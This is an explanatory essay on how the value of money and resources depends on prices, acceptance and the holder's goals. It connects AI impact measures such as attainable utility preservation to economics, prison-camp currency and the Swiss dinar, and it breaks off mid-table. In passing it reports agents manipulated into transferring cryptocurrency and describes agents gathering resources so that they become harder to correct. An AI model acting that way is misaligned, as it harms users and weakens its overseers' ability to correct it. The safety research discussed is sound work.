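# Why the value of money and other resources depends on context, and how impact measures can account for it

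## What is a resource, and what does an impact measure measure?

A resource is something that can be used for several different goals, and using it for one leaves less for the others. Money is the most familiar example; others include fuel, land, computing time and hours of work. People value resources mostly for what they can do with them later, so the worth of a given amount depends on prices, what its holder already has and what the holder is trying to achieve. Economists have long studied this dependence. Some AI researchers encountered it while trying to build an *impact measure*, a rule that scores how large an effect an agent's action has, so that a designer can penalise large effects. Earning, spending or destroying money affects the world, so an impact measure has to score that effect.

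### Resources and opportunity cost

Each half of the definition excludes something. A non-refundable, non-transferable concert ticket is scarce and costs money, but it isn't a resource in this sense because it serves only one goal. A recipe is useful for any number of dinners, but it isn't a resource either, because cooking from it leaves it just as available for the next dinner. Many things that never run out are still resources, because using them for one goal makes them unavailable for others for a while. For example, a van making a delivery in the north of a city can't make one in the south until it gets back.

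Whether a thing is a resource therefore depends on who holds it. For a collector whose single aim is to own a particular rare coin, the coin is the goal, and they have nothing to spend it on. For nearly everyone else, a coin has *instrumental value*, the value a thing has because of what it helps to bring about. Money is a *generalised resource*, meaning it serves a very wide range of goals because its holder can exchange it for other things. So thrift in pursuing a goal makes sense only if a person has other goals too. Someone furnishing a kitchen has reason to do it cheaply because the money saved can go to something else they care about. The same reason doesn't apply to all of a person's goals taken together, because they have no further goal to save the money for.

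Economists usually define the *opportunity cost* of a choice as the value of the best alternative given up. If a person who earns $25 an hour leaves work for an hour to buy $200 of office supplies, the trip costs them $225, including $25 in lost pay. Work on AI agents needs a broader definition that covers whatever becomes less attainable when someone commits a resource or an action to one goal, even if no money is spent. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) gives the example of a hike, after which the hiker can't reach the airport as quickly.

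### Attainable utility

We can put numbers on these ideas using terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns from numerical scores. A *state* is a complete description of the situation at one moment, including how much money the agent holds. An *action* is something the agent can do in a state, and it leads to a next state, perhaps with some randomness. A *reward function* assigns a number to each action in each state. A designer uses it to specify a goal, for example by giving 1 for reaching the door and 0 for everything else. A *discount factor*, written γ and usually a little below 1, shrinks rewards that arrive later. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 three steps away counts for 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. If γ is 1, later rewards count in full.

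The *attainable utility* of a goal is how well an agent can expect to do at that goal from its present situation if it pursues the goal as well as it can. For a goal *g* with reward function *R<sub>g</sub>*, starting from state *s*, it is

$$V_g(s) = \max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R_g(s_t, a_t) \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right]$$

Here π is a policy, meaning a rule for choosing an action in every state, *t* counts the steps, and 𝔼 stands for an average over chance. The formula gives the highest discounted total reward that any policy can achieve on average. Reinforcement-learning textbooks call this the optimal value function, and Turner and colleagues also call it "attainable utility".

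Because that formula takes a maximum, attainable utility measures what an agent could get, which may be very different from what it has. *Towards a New Impact Measure*, an essay that proposes an impact measure built on this quantity, illustrates the difference by comparing the number of dollars a person has now with the number of additional dollars the person could get within a year by acting optimally. A newly qualified surgeon, for example, may have an empty bank account but could earn a lot within a year.

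The value of extra money for a goal is then a subtraction. Write *s* + *m* for a situation that matches *s* in every respect except that the holder has *m* more:

$$\text{value of } m \text{ for goal } g = V_g(s + m) - V_g(s)$$

That is the attainable utility with the money minus the attainable utility without it. Money has no term of its own on the right-hand side. It matters only through the best plan it makes possible, so even a large sum is worth nothing to that goal if it doesn't allow a better plan. If the holder can ignore the extra money and nobody else reacts to it, the difference can't be negative, because every old plan is still available.

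People seem to judge events in general by a similar comparison. Turner (2019) observes in *Deducing Impact* that a traffic jam is a serious problem for a late commuter, while everybody else hardly cares. He also gives the example of the sun exploding. People who had grown up expecting this would find it momentous to learn that it won't happen, whereas the rest of us already assume it won't. In the comments under *Attainable Utility Theory*, the next post in the series, a reader objected that a taxi driver's plans change completely on hearing where the passenger is going, even though no address is better or worse than another. The reply was that the driver's attainable utility hasn't changed, so the driver has learned something without being affected in the relevant sense. The reader thought "impact" was precisely the word for such a change of plans. The disagreement is partly about the word,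 but it shows that a new plan with the same prospects scores zero on this measure.

### What an impact measure is for

Designers rarely manage to write down everything they care about. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) notes that it may be easy to reward an agent for making a widget but very hard to penalise each of the bad things it might do along the way. A *side effect* is a change an agent causes that its task did not require. The textbook chapter *13.10 Social Impact* gives the example of a delivery robot that should not spill coffee on the carpet or run over cats, although outdoors it may have no way to avoid ants. If its reward depends only on speed, the best policy may well include some spilling and running over. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) covers only side effects that would remain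 even if an oracle supplied the optimal policy for the reward as written, which better training cannot remove because they result from the reward itself.

Turner and colleagues treat specifying goals as a game with many rounds. In each round, the designers supply a reward function, the agent works out and follows the best policy for it, and the designers correct the function after seeing what went wrong. This works only if the agent can still do well under the corrected function after the early rounds. A factory robot that goes to the wrong place wastes a few minutes, but one that breaks expensive equipment does damage that a better reward function can't undo the next day. The equipment is a resource because the factory could have used it to make many kinds of widget. Losing it therefore makes many objectives harder to achieve, quite possibly including the one the designers should have written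 down. The central hypothesis of this line of work is that an agent which keeps its ability to pursue many goals will tend to keep its ability to pursue the right one, even though nobody has told it which one that is.

Most proposals share a general form, which Lindner and colleagues write roughly like this:

$$R(s_t) = R_{\text{spec}}(s_t) - \lambda \, d(s_t, b_t)$$

The first term on the right is the reward the designer specified. The rule compares the result of an action with the *baseline* *b<sub>t</sub>*, for example what would follow if the agent did nothing at this step. The function *d* measures how far the actual state is from the baseline, and λ sets how much task performance the designer is willing to give up to keep that distance small. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, add that the agent also needs a model of the world good enough to predict the results of its actions,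 since otherwise it can't calculate *d*.

The difficulty starts with choosing *d*. Every action changes an enormous amount if we count atoms. Naiff and Goel retell a thought experiment in which an AI works out that its actions have tipped the Earth very slightly off balance, which will shift the orbits of the planets over a billion years. Killing every human being would displace a trivial amount of mass in comparison. A useful *d* therefore has to track something closer to what people care about, and one option is attainable utilities. Turner and colleagues propose *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), which penalises changes in how well the agent could do at a set of *auxiliary goals*, meaning goals other than its task. An earlier, related measure, *relative reachability*, penalises only losses in the agent's ability to reach states of the world.

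Some large changes are good. The justification Lindner and colleagues report for penalising change anyway is that people have already arranged most environments to suit themselves, so a big unrequested change is more likely to hurt than to help. They call the penalty a coarse approximation, which seems right. On AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Alex Turner described two hopes for impact measures. The practical one is a robot that does its job in a room full of fragile things without breaking them. The ambitious one is a very capable AI that does something useful under an incomplete goal while leaving the world mostly as it was. He had become less optimistic about the ambitious one, partly because he expected competing firms to keep raising the amount of impact they allow.

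The practical version has become more pressing as language models have started to act through software tools. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) traces several incidents to tools that let agents take irreversible actions, such as sending emails, executing code and modifying databases. It also reports that criminals have manipulated agents into transferring cryptocurrency worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. So far, penalties like those described above are little used for language-model agents. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly looked for these agents' unrequested effects during evaluation, for instance by having a second model simulate the tools so that risky actions have no real consequences.

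An agent may gather too many resources, or it may destroy those that others rely on. Gathering is worrying because money, computing power and access help with many goals (how many is disputed), so an agent with a faulty goal and a large store of resources can do more harm and is harder to correct. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) considered limiting how much control an agent has over the future, reasoning that greater control tends to bring larger side effects. Destruction includes ordinary use. *Towards a New Impact Measure* gives the example of making paperclips. Making one leaves almost all of the agent's energy free for other purposes, whereas turning the planet into paperclips uses up energy that nobody will get back. Gathering resources raises the agent's own attainable utilities and using resources up lowers them, so a measure designed around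 one worry can easily miss the other.

### The token shop

A small example makes the subtraction concrete. A shop sells a loaf for 1 token, a book for 2 and a boat ticket for 4, and watching the sunset is free. Each of these is a goal that scores 1 if the holder achieves it and 0 if not. The holder pursues one goal at a time, later rewards count as much as earlier ones, and the shop does not buy anything back. The attainable utilities are then:

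| Tokens held | Loaf | Book | Ticket | Sunset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 or more | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With 2 extra tokens, a person who had none gains two goals, the loaf and the book. A person who had 2 gains only the ticket, and a person who had 4 gains nothing. The sunset column never changes, because tokens don't make the sunset any easier to watch.

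Each column shows whether the holder could achieve that goal if it were the only one. The bottom row therefore means that 4 tokens are enough for any single goal, but the holder can't have both the ticket and the book. Spending tokens on one goal can put another out of reach, depending on how many tokens the buyer has. The loaf always costs 1 token. Someone who buys it with 4 tokens has 3 left, and the ticket drops from 1 to 0. Someone who buys it with 5 has 4 left and can still achieve any one of the other goals.

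The same applies when a designer gives an agent the wrong task. Suppose the designer sends it out with 4 tokens to buy a loaf, and realises afterwards that they needed the boat ticket instead. The agent did as it was told, but it is now one token short of the ticket price. With 5 tokens, it could have bought the loaf and still had enough for the ticket.

Finally, suppose the shop closes for good and nobody else accepts tokens. Every row of the table becomes (0, 0, 0, 1). The tokens still exist, but adding 2 or even 2,000 more makes no additional goals attainable for anyone.

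## Why is the same sum of money worth more in one place, or to one person, than another?

Prices in the token shop never changed, and until it closed everyone knew what a token would buy. Real currencies are less dependable because prices change, sellers can refuse a banknote, and two people with identical notes may be able to do very different things with them.

### Prices

Economists have a standard way of writing down what a sum of money can do for a buyer. The buyer has money *m* and faces a list of prices *p*. A *utility function*, written *u*, gives each basket of goods a number, with higher numbers for baskets the buyer prefers. The *indirect utility function* *v*(*p*, *m*) is the highest of these numbers that the buyer can afford:

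$$v(p, m) = \max_{x}\; u(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad p \cdot x \le m$$

Here *x* is a basket of goods and *p* · *x* is its cost. The function is called "indirect" because money and prices affect the buyer only by determining which baskets they can afford. It is the special case of attainable utility in which the whole plan is one shopping trip.

Suppose a buyer has $100, rice costs $1 a kilo, and cloth costs $4 a metre. Her utility is the square root of *x* times *y*, where *x* is kilos of rice and *y* is metres of cloth, so she wants some of each. If she spends *s* dollars on rice, she gets *s* kilos of rice and (100 − *s*)/4 metres of cloth. Her utility is highest when *s* is 50, so she buys 50 kilos and 12.5 metres, and her utility is the square root of 625, which is 25. If both prices double, she buys 25 kilos and 6.25 metres with the same $100, and her highest possible utility is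 12.5.

If her money doubles along with the prices, she has $200, rice costs $2 and cloth costs $8. Her limit is 2*x* + 8*y* ≤ 200, which is the old limit, *x* + 4*y* ≤ 100, with both sides multiplied by 2. She can afford exactly the same baskets as before, so the highest utility she can reach is again 25. The same reasoning holds for any utility function, because the set of baskets she can afford hasn't changed. Hornstein and Krusell, in *Money*, a chapter of a macroeconomics textbook, make the related point that when money is only a unit of account, only the relative prices of goods matter. But everything has to double, including savings and debts. If prices double and these don't, a person with $100 in savings loses and a person who owes $100 gains.

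Utility numbers only rank outcomes, so the fall from 25 to 12.5 after the first price rise doesn't show that her $100 lost half its value. If we had used *x* times *y* without the square root, she would have made the same purchases, but the number would have fallen by three quarters, from 625 to about 156. A more reliable measure is how much money she would need to be as well off as before, which is $200 on either scale.

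That question also has different answers for different people. Suppose only cloth goes up, from $4 to $8, and compare three buyers with $100 each:

| What the buyer wants | Best attainable before | Best attainable after | Money needed to be as well off as before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only rice | 100 kilos | 100 kilos | $100 |
| Both, as above | 25 | 17.7 | $141 |
| Only cloth | 25 metres | 12.5 metres | $200 |

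The change in the value of $100 therefore depends on the buyer, even though all three use the same shop. An official inflation rate averages price changes across a typical basket of goods and services, so the closer a person's purchases are to that basket, the better the rate fits them.

### Acceptance

Everything above assumes that the shop accepts dollars. It isn't obvious why any shop should accept *fiat money*, which has no use of its own and which nobody has promised to exchange for anything useful.

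Suppose a baker is offered a note for a loaf that is worth 3 to her. She can later try to exchange the note for candles worth 5 to her, and she thinks the candle seller will accept it with probability *q*. On average the note brings her 5*q*, so she should accept it if *q* is above 0.6. If everyone else is in a similar position, they will all accept the note if they all expect acceptance and all refuse it if they all expect refusal, so either expectation turns out to be correct. With the same note, both outcomes are *equilibria*, situations in which nobody can do better by acting differently while the others carry on as they are.

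The economist Paul Samuelson described a version of this in 1958 with a model of overlapping generations, which Hornstein and Krusell work through. Each person lives for two periods, food can't be stored, and the young can't save by lending to the old, who won't be alive to repay them. Say that a person has 10 units of food when young and 2 when old, and wants to even this out. At the start, the old hold 4 notes. There are two possible equilibria. If a note buys 1 unit of food in both periods, the young person trades 4 units for the 4 notes and eats 6, then spends the notes in old age and eats 6 again. If the young expect the notes to be worthless next period, they keep their food and eat 10 when young and 2 when old.

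There are other equilibria in between. A note might buy 0.75 units of food in the first period, 0.375 in the next, then about 0.11, then about 0.02. Everyone sees the decline coming, but each young generation still holds all the notes, because a poor way of saving is better than none. With 8 notes instead of 4, a note in the steady equilibrium would buy half a unit and everyone would eat what they ate before, which is the doubling result again. If people had more food in old age than in youth, nobody would want to save, and the notes would be worthless in every equilibrium. So acceptance depends on expectations, but people must also have some need that the money meets.

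Samuelson's notes serve as savings, whereas *On money as a medium of exchange* (1989), by Nobuhiro Kiyotaki and Randall Wright, explains money as a means of trade. Their economy has three kinds of people. The first makes good 1 and consumes good 2, the second makes good 2 and consumes good 3, and the third makes good 3 and consumes good 1. People meet in random pairs, and when two of different kinds meet, at most one wants to consume what the other makes. A maker of good 1 who meets a maker of good 3 must decide whether to accept good 3, which she doesn't want, hoping to trade it to someone who does. If she accepts it, good 3 is serving as money.

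Kiyotaki and Wright then add an object that nobody consumes. According to the encyclopedia entry *Kiyotaki–Wright model of money*, nobody accepts the object if nobody expects others to accept it later, but it can circulate everywhere if everyone expects everyone else to accept it. Kiyotaki (1992), in *Acceptability, Means of Payment, and Media of Exchange*, argues that social convention matters more than an object's own characteristics, but that people won't accept something that is especially costly to hold.

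Fiat money is fragile because sellers accept it only if they expect to be able to spend it later. If everybody knows that trade will stop on a certain day, no seller will take the money on that day. Sellers on the day before can work this out, so they refuse it too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier day, back to the present. Money with a known last day therefore needs some other backing for sellers to accept it.

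### Cigarettes in a prison camp

Radford's *The Economic Organisation of a P.O.W. Camp* (1945) describes camps of 1,200 to 2,500 Allied prisoners in wartime Italy and Germany. The prisoners got roughly equal rations and Red Cross parcels, then traded. They started with plain swaps, such as a non-smoker's cigarettes for a smoker's chocolate. By the end of the first month, they were quoting prices in cigarettes instead of jam or tinned beef. Once notice boards made prices well known, everyone accepted cigarettes as payment, including non-smokers, who used them to buy things at another time and place.

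For almost all prisoners in the same huts, Germany's legal currency, the Reichsmark, bought less than a packet of cigarettes did. Prisoners could get Reichsmarks, but the canteen sold few articles for them, and they hardly circulated except to settle gambling debts. A few men, however, reportedly made large sums in marks by selling coffee over the wire to the Munich black market.

Prices in cigarettes rose and fell with the supply of cigarettes. The Red Cross issue was 25 or 50 cigarettes per prisoner per week when it came regularly, but several hundred thousand might arrive within a fortnight, and prices then soared. As men smoked their stocks, prices fell. So 100 cigarettes bought much more food just before a big delivery than just after it. In August 1944 the supplies of food parcels and cigarettes both halved. Food prices fell a little, although the prisoners had expected them to stay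 the same because both supplies had shrunk equally. Smokers were less willing to cut back on cigarettes than on food, which took even more of the money out of circulation.

Expectations could move prices without any change in supply. One morning in March 1945, a rumour spread that parcels and cigarettes had arrived. Within ten minutes Radford sold a treacle ration for 4 cigarettes, having failed to sell it for 3. By ten o'clock the rumour had been denied, and nobody would buy treacle for the rest of the day, even at 2.

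Cigarettes were not pure fiat money, because prisoners could smoke them. In the summer of 1944 the camp's restaurant and shop also introduced a paper currency, the Bully Mark, named after tinned beef and worth one cigarette. The shop issued marks only in exchange for food, so food backed every mark. This full backing dealt with the problem of the known last day. Radford explains that a normal bank can issue more money than it has backing for, but the camp's issuers couldn't, because they expected the camp to disperse before long and would then have to redeem all the marks.

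For a while the Bully Mark looked as if it might replace the cigarette. After the August cuts, though, the restaurant could no longer get the right foods, and the shop filled up with dried fruit and chocolate that the restaurant couldn't buy. The mark fell to four fifths of a cigarette and then further, until nobody outside the restaurant would take it. Every holder eventually got full payment in cups of coffee or prunes. Radford remarks that they suffered no actual loss of market value, yet men who had given cigarettes or good jam for their marks were aggrieved at the restricted choice, because they had expected to be able to buy anything in the camp. Measuring only the mark's backing would not have revealed this problem.

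Berg (2013), in *Was "Cigarette-Money" in World War II POW Camps a Case of Commodity Money Origination?*, disputes some writers' claim that the camp shows that money in general grew out of useful commodities. The Red Cross and the German authorities controlled what came into the camp, and the prisoners had grown up with money, so the camp is weak evidence about how money began. It is better evidence about acceptance, since the non-smokers' behaviour is hard to explain in any other way. The evidence is still one man's account, written within months of his release, of a place where nobody had to trade to survive.

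### The Swiss dinar

Iraq provided a purer test. *The Institutions of Monetary Policy* (King, 2004), a lecture King gave while governor of the Bank of England, describes a currency that outlasted its issuer. After the Gulf War of 1991, the Kurdish north of Iraq was separate in practice from the south, which Saddam Hussein still ruled. UN sanctions kept his government from importing banknotes, so it printed large numbers of poor-quality notes at home. The face value of cash in circulation rose from 22 billion dinars at the end of 1991 to 584 billion four years later. Inflation averaged about 250% a year, so cash held for a year lost more than two-thirds of its buying power.

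In 1993 Iraq's old 25-dinar note stopped being money in the south of the country but still bought groceries in the north. The central bank in Baghdad announced that May that it would withdraw the note and gave citizens three weeks to exchange it. The notes were known as "Swiss" dinars because a British firm had printed them from plates made in Switzerland. People in the north, who held about five sevenths of them, had no opportunity to exchange theirs. They kept using the notes, although nobody had issued any since 1989, no government or central bank backed them, and no law required anyone to accept them.

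By the time Saddam fell in 2003, one Swiss dinar exchanged for around 300 of the new southern ones, because the supply of Swiss dinars was fixed while southern dinars kept being printed. The Swiss dinar's rise against the US dollar is more surprising. A dollar bought about 18 Swiss dinars in May 2002 and only about 6 a year later. The loss of worn-out notes can't explain a threefold rise in one year. In October 2002, the Kurdish regional government observed that the dollar was stable in foreign markets, so the cause had to be local.

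King's political explanation is that, as the war approached, people in the north thought it more likely that a new Iraqi authority would one day honour their notes. He compares the exchange rate with the price of a betting contract that would pay out if Saddam lost power by the end of June 2003, and the Swiss dinar strengthened as the contract's price rose. The expectation proved right in July 2003, when the occupying authority announced a new currency and offered as much of it for one Swiss dinar as for 150 southern ones.

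An essay on Econlib, an economics website, sides with Samuelson in arguing that people take money mainly because they know others will take it from them, and that government backing matters less. The Swiss dinar gives some support to both explanations. For most of the 1990s, rescue by a future government must have seemed remote, yet the notes still circulated, so mutual acceptance seems to have been enough to keep them in use. But their price in the last year seems to have depended heavily on hopes of official backing. One episode can't cleanly separate the two explanations, because people may well have accepted the notes in 1995 partly on a slim hope of redemption.

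Acceptance also varied from note to note. Forgers had copied the 10,000-dinar southern note so often that anyone holding one might find out at the bank that it was fake. The same face value therefore traded for less in 10,000-dinar notes than in 250-dinar notes.

The choice of basket also matters when judging the official rate of 150, because how much a northerner gained by converting his savings depended on what he wanted to buy. Estimates from around the time officials were setting the rate suggest that an engineer's wages in the two parts of Iraq would have been equal at 128 southern dinars to one Swiss dinar, the price of his shoes at 100, and the price of his suit at 133. At 150, a northerner who spent his converted savings in southern shops could therefore buy 50% more shoes than at home, but only about 13% more suits.

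### The holder's goals and abilities

Two people in the same town, with the same prices and accepted currency, can still get different things from $100. What each person gets depends on how much they already have, as the token shop example showed, and on what they want and are able to do.

*Value Impact*, the post before *Deducing Impact* in Turner's series, divides the effects of an event into two parts. *Value impact* is the part that matters to agents with particular goals. Turner imagines robots on the planet Pebblia who care only about pebbles. If all the pebbles turn into blocks of obsidian, it's a catastrophe for the robots, but a human would hardly mind. *Objective impact* is the part that matters to agents in general. If an asteroid is about to strike the Earth, a robot there has as much reason to worry as a human, because it can't collect pebbles once it's destroyed. A promotion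 usually has both kinds of impact. The new duties matter to people who wanted that job, and the extra pay is useful to almost anyone.

"Objective" here means independent of goals, so something objective can still depend on place. In Turner's example, finding $100 matters to agents in the finder's position but to nobody on the far side of the universe. A reader of the post objected that cash would be useless on Pebblia if the local economy consisted of swapping pebbles for pebbles, so its importance depends on a shared context. Turner agreed that resources like cash get their importance from how they affect future possibilities, and that this depends heavily on context. The Reichsmark in the camp is a real example of the reader's point.

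Another reader asked whether an effect on half of all agents, or on a tenth, would count as an effect on "agents in general". Turner declined to draw a line, arguing that natural events tend to affect either nearly all agents or very few. Money doesn't fit this pattern very neatly. A non-transferable $100 voucher for GameStop, a chain of video game shops, is an example from one comment. It helps with more goals than a concert ticket but far fewer than $100 in cash. Within a few months, the Bully Mark went from a currency that bought nearly anything in the camp to a voucher for coffee and prunes. It seems better to treat the distinction as a matter of degree, and to ask what share of goals a sum of money helps with and by how much.

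Turner also notes that one event can affect agents unequally because, apart from their goals, they differ in capabilities, position and knowledge. Ore in the hills is useless to a settler whose tools can't reach it, and a forest flooded by the sea is worse for deer but better for fish. In Radford's camp, where cigarettes served as money, a tin of salmon that sold for about 20 cigarettes could differ in price by 2 between one end of a hut and the other, so where a man slept could affect what he paid. One prisoner knew Urdu, which let him buy meat from the Sikh prisoners and sell them butter and jam in return. Another trader began with about 50 cigarettes, checked every notice board several times a day, and bought whatever he found underpriced. He lived on the profits and smoked steadily while keeping his capital intact. Most men would have used 50 cigarettes for a week's smoking or a few rations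 of bread.

Turner asks readers to track how a person's attainable utilities change when the person wins the lottery, spends most of the money on a majority stake in a large logging company, and sees the company fail two months later. To add figures, suppose the prize is $100 million, the stake costs $90 million, and the winner had no savings and can't resell the stake in time. Consider three goals: a year off work, which costs $100,000; a new hospital wing, which costs $50 million; and a say in how this company manages its forests, which requires the stake.

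| Moment | Year off | Hospital wing | Say over the forests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the win | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After the win | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After buying the stake | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| After the company fails | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The win raises every column, which is why a windfall comes close to being an objective impact. The purchase leaves the forest column unchanged, because the winner could already get a say over the forests by buying the company. It also closes off the hospital wing, which is the opportunity cost of the purchase. The failure then removes the one large goal that remained, but the last row is still better than the first because $10 million is left.

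If the winner could have resold the stake for $90 million at any time before the failure, the hospital column would have stayed at 1 until then, and the failure would have put both goals out of reach at the same time. The company may also have been beyond saving already on the day of the purchase, in which case the 1 in the forest column was a mistake. Turner calculates attainable utility from what the agent believes, so on his account the loss occurs when the winner hears the bad news. An observer who had seen the company's books would date it two months earlier.

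Political philosophers met much the same problem when they asked what a just society should share out. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls proposed *primary goods*, which are things a rational person would want whatever else they want. His list includes rights, liberties and opportunities as well as income and wealth. Primary goods are all-purpose means, so money counts as one for the same reason that it counts as a generalised resource. Rawls also favoured this kind of list because he thought claims of justice should rest on things people can check in public, and income is easier to check than wellbeing.

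Amartya Sen objected that the same resources give different people different abilities. Suppose two neighbours each have $50 and want to visit a friend across town. One takes the bus for $3. The other uses a wheelchair, the bus has no ramp, and an adapted taxi costs $40. After the trip, the first has $47 left and the second has $10, although they started with the same amount of money. Sen proposed comparing *capabilities* instead, meaning what people are actually able to do and be. In the notation of the first section, the two neighbours have the same *m* and different *s*, because the state includes a person's body and the local buses as well as the bank balance. Attainable utility is therefore closer to Sen's measure than to Rawls's, although it can't be calculated without a list of goals.

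Sen's point is about unequal abilities. Differences in what people want cause a separate difficulty, which Tungodden and Vallentyne, in *Liberal Resourcism*, develop. They start from a rule that looks safe. If one person has more of every resource than another, the first is better off. They add that when we compare two situations for the same person, we should go by that person's own view of a good life. They argue that the two rules together lead to contradiction. It takes only two people to see why. Write (10, 3) for $10 and 3 hours of leisure. Ana cares mostly about money and prefers (10, 3) to (6, 8). Ben cares mostly about leisure and prefers (5, 7) to (11, 4). Then:

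- Ana with (10, 3) is better off than Ana with (6, 8), by her own ranking.
- Ana with (6, 8) is better off than Ben with (5, 7), since she has more of both.
- Ben with (5, 7) is better off than Ben with (11, 4), by his own ranking.
- Ben with (11, 4) is better off than Ana with (10, 3), since he has more of both.

The chain implies that Ana at (10, 3) is better off than herself. Tungodden and Vallentyne find a way to keep such a theory consistent, but it leaves a great many comparisons between people unanswered. This limits what we can mean by saying that $100 is worth more to one person than to another. We can say that it buys her more goods, or that it lets her achieve a larger share of some agreed list of goals. To say that it does her more good overall, we need a common scale for different people's lives, which we can't get from their choices or their bank balances.

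### Money kept for its own sake

Misers look like a clear counterexample to the assumption we have made so far, that money matters only because of what its holder can do with it. A miser wants to have coins and hates to spend them, even on things that would make life better.

The usual reply is that the miser, like the coin collector in the first section, simply has a goal about holding money. We can write a reward function that gives 1 for each coin in the chest at each step, so that attainable utility rises with every coin. This reply works, but if any attachment to money can become a goal in this way, no behaviour could ever contradict the claim that money matters only through the goals it serves. Turner accepted something close to this in the comments under *Attainable Utility Theory*. A reader was struggling to find a non-tautological meaning in the claim that nothing is a big deal unless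 it affects one's ability to get what one wants. Turner answered that the claim *is* tautological, but defended it as a useful reminder because earlier writing on impact had concentrated on changes to objects and missed the point.

One way to ask whether someone values money for its uses or for itself is to imagine that the only shop that accepts their tokens closes. A saver no longer has a reason to keep the tokens, because they can't be spent, but a miser still has as many as before. Another way is to imagine that all prices and everyone's money double. A saver whose $100 becomes $200 can buy only what they could before, so they are no better off, but a miser who cares about the number of coins has twice as many.

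By this standard most of the prisoners were savers, since they abandoned the Bully Mark once it stopped buying the foods they wanted. Economists generally assume that people value money for what it buys, even in models that put money directly into the utility function, as if people enjoyed holding it. Hornstein and Krusell explain that these models use *real* balances, the amount of money divided by the price level, so doubling money and prices together changes nothing. They also describe the models as less ambitious than theories of why people use money at all, since the models assume money is useful without explaining why.

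Status is a harder case. Some people may want money so that they are invited to the right houses, and for them it is a means like any other. Others may just want to be richer than their neighbours. For them, an extra $1,000 is worth a lot if it moves them past a neighbour, and nothing if every neighbour gets $1,000 too. Their goal is about holding money, but how well they achieve it depends on other people's holdings as well as their own.

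The feeling of security that money gives comes only partly from the options it provides. John Maynard Keynes thought that holding money calms people's worry about the future, and some of his followers add that there is good reason for this in an economy where people need money to live. Attainable utility already includes much of the benefit, because it averages over chance. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that a person's boiler will fail this winter, and a repair costs $1,000. Having the $1,000 raises the probability of staying warm from 90% to 100%, even if the boiler never fails and the money stays in the bank. The calm is a separate benefit. If the bank collapses overnight, a customer who hasn't heard about it still feels calm but is no longer protected. To count the calm, we have to add feeling safe as a goal in its own right, and that goal depends on what the person believes about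 the money.

People can also value a currency for what it stands for. *The Effects of a Regional Currency on Cultural Identity in Kurdistan (1990-2003)* (Subasi, 2023), a doctoral thesis based on interviews, studies whether the Swiss dinar helped to form a shared identity among Kurds. If it did, a northerner may have had a reason to prefer Swiss dinars to dollars of the same buying power. The exchange rate alone couldn't show this, because people can pay the same price for a note whether they are proud of it or expect to get good value when they spend it. Misers present a similar problem. While the shop is open, a miser and a cautious saver both leave their tokens in the chest, so an observer can't tell them apart until it closes.

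## How can a set of future options be given a number?

Attainable utility is calculated for one goal at a time, but people often save money before they know what they will want it for. Similarly, the designers of an AI agent may expect to correct its goal later. A single number for the whole *option set* would help in both cases. The option set is all the futures an agent can bring about from its current situation.

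### Counting options

The simplest number is a count. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, ask when one menu of options gives a person more freedom than another. They start from three rules:

- Any two menus with a single option offer equal freedom, since neither leaves any choice.
- Adding a second option to a menu of one gives strictly more freedom.
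- Adding the same new option to two menus, or removing it again, doesn't change how they compare.

Counting options is the only way to rank menus that satisfies all of these mild-sounding rules. Suppose one menu has a loaf and a book, and another has a ticket and a sunset. The loaf alone equals the ticket alone, so adding the book to both shows that loaf and book equal ticket and book. The book alone equals the sunset alone, so adding the ticket to both shows that ticket and book equal ticket and sunset. The two original menus are therefore equal, and similar steps work for any two menus of the same size. Longer menus rank higher because the loaf and book beat the loaf alone, and adding the ticket to both shows that three options beat two.

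Pattanaik and Xu themselves call counting a "naive principle". Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, weakens their rules and finds that the first matters most. If we keep that rule and relax the other two, the only possible rankings count options up to some limit and ignore any beyond it. Counting is reasonable if we know nothing about the options, but we usually know something. The first rule implies that a graduate whose only option is the job she wants has exactly as much freedom as one whose only option is a job she hates. Counting also depends on where one option ends and the next begins, since a book with a choice of red or blue cover could count as one option or two.

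### Tastes that are not yet known

The indirect utility function from the previous section goes to the other extreme. It values a menu by its best option and ignores the rest, which makes sense for someone who already knows what she will want. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who behave as if they don't know. They choose a menu now and an item from it later, and they may prefer having both of two items on the menu to having either one alone. Nobody with a single known taste would have that preference. Kreps showed that, under weak conditions, such a person ranks menus as if by the sum

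$$V(A) = \sum_{s} \max_{b \in A} U(b, s)$$

Here *A* is the menu, *b* is an item on it, and each *s* is a taste the person might turn out to have. *U*(*b*, *s*) is the score of item *b* according to taste *s*. We take the best score on the menu for each taste and add up these scores. If one taste is twice as likely as another, we can double its scores.

An example from Foster shows how this differs from counting options. Kamala likes films with dancing on some nights and films with fighting on others. Film W scores 5 on a dance night and −5 on a fight night, film Z scores −3 and 3, and film Y scores 0 on both. Each film alone adds up to 0. A menu of W and Z scores 5 + 3 = 8, because she can match the film to her mood. Adding Y leaves the total at 8 because she would never pick it, whereas the count would rise from 2 to 3. Y adds nothing only because Kamala learns her mood before she picks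 a film. If she had to book in advance, she might want Y as the safe choice.

The main weakness of Kreps's sum is that we can't read a person's tastes off it. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, consider someone who simply prefers longer menus. With three items, either of these lists of tastes would explain her choices:

| Item | Scores under the first three tastes | Scores under the other three tastes |
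|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 1, 1 | 2, 1, 0 |
| B | 1, 2, 1 | 0, 2, 1 |
| C | 1, 1, 2 | 1, 0, 2 |

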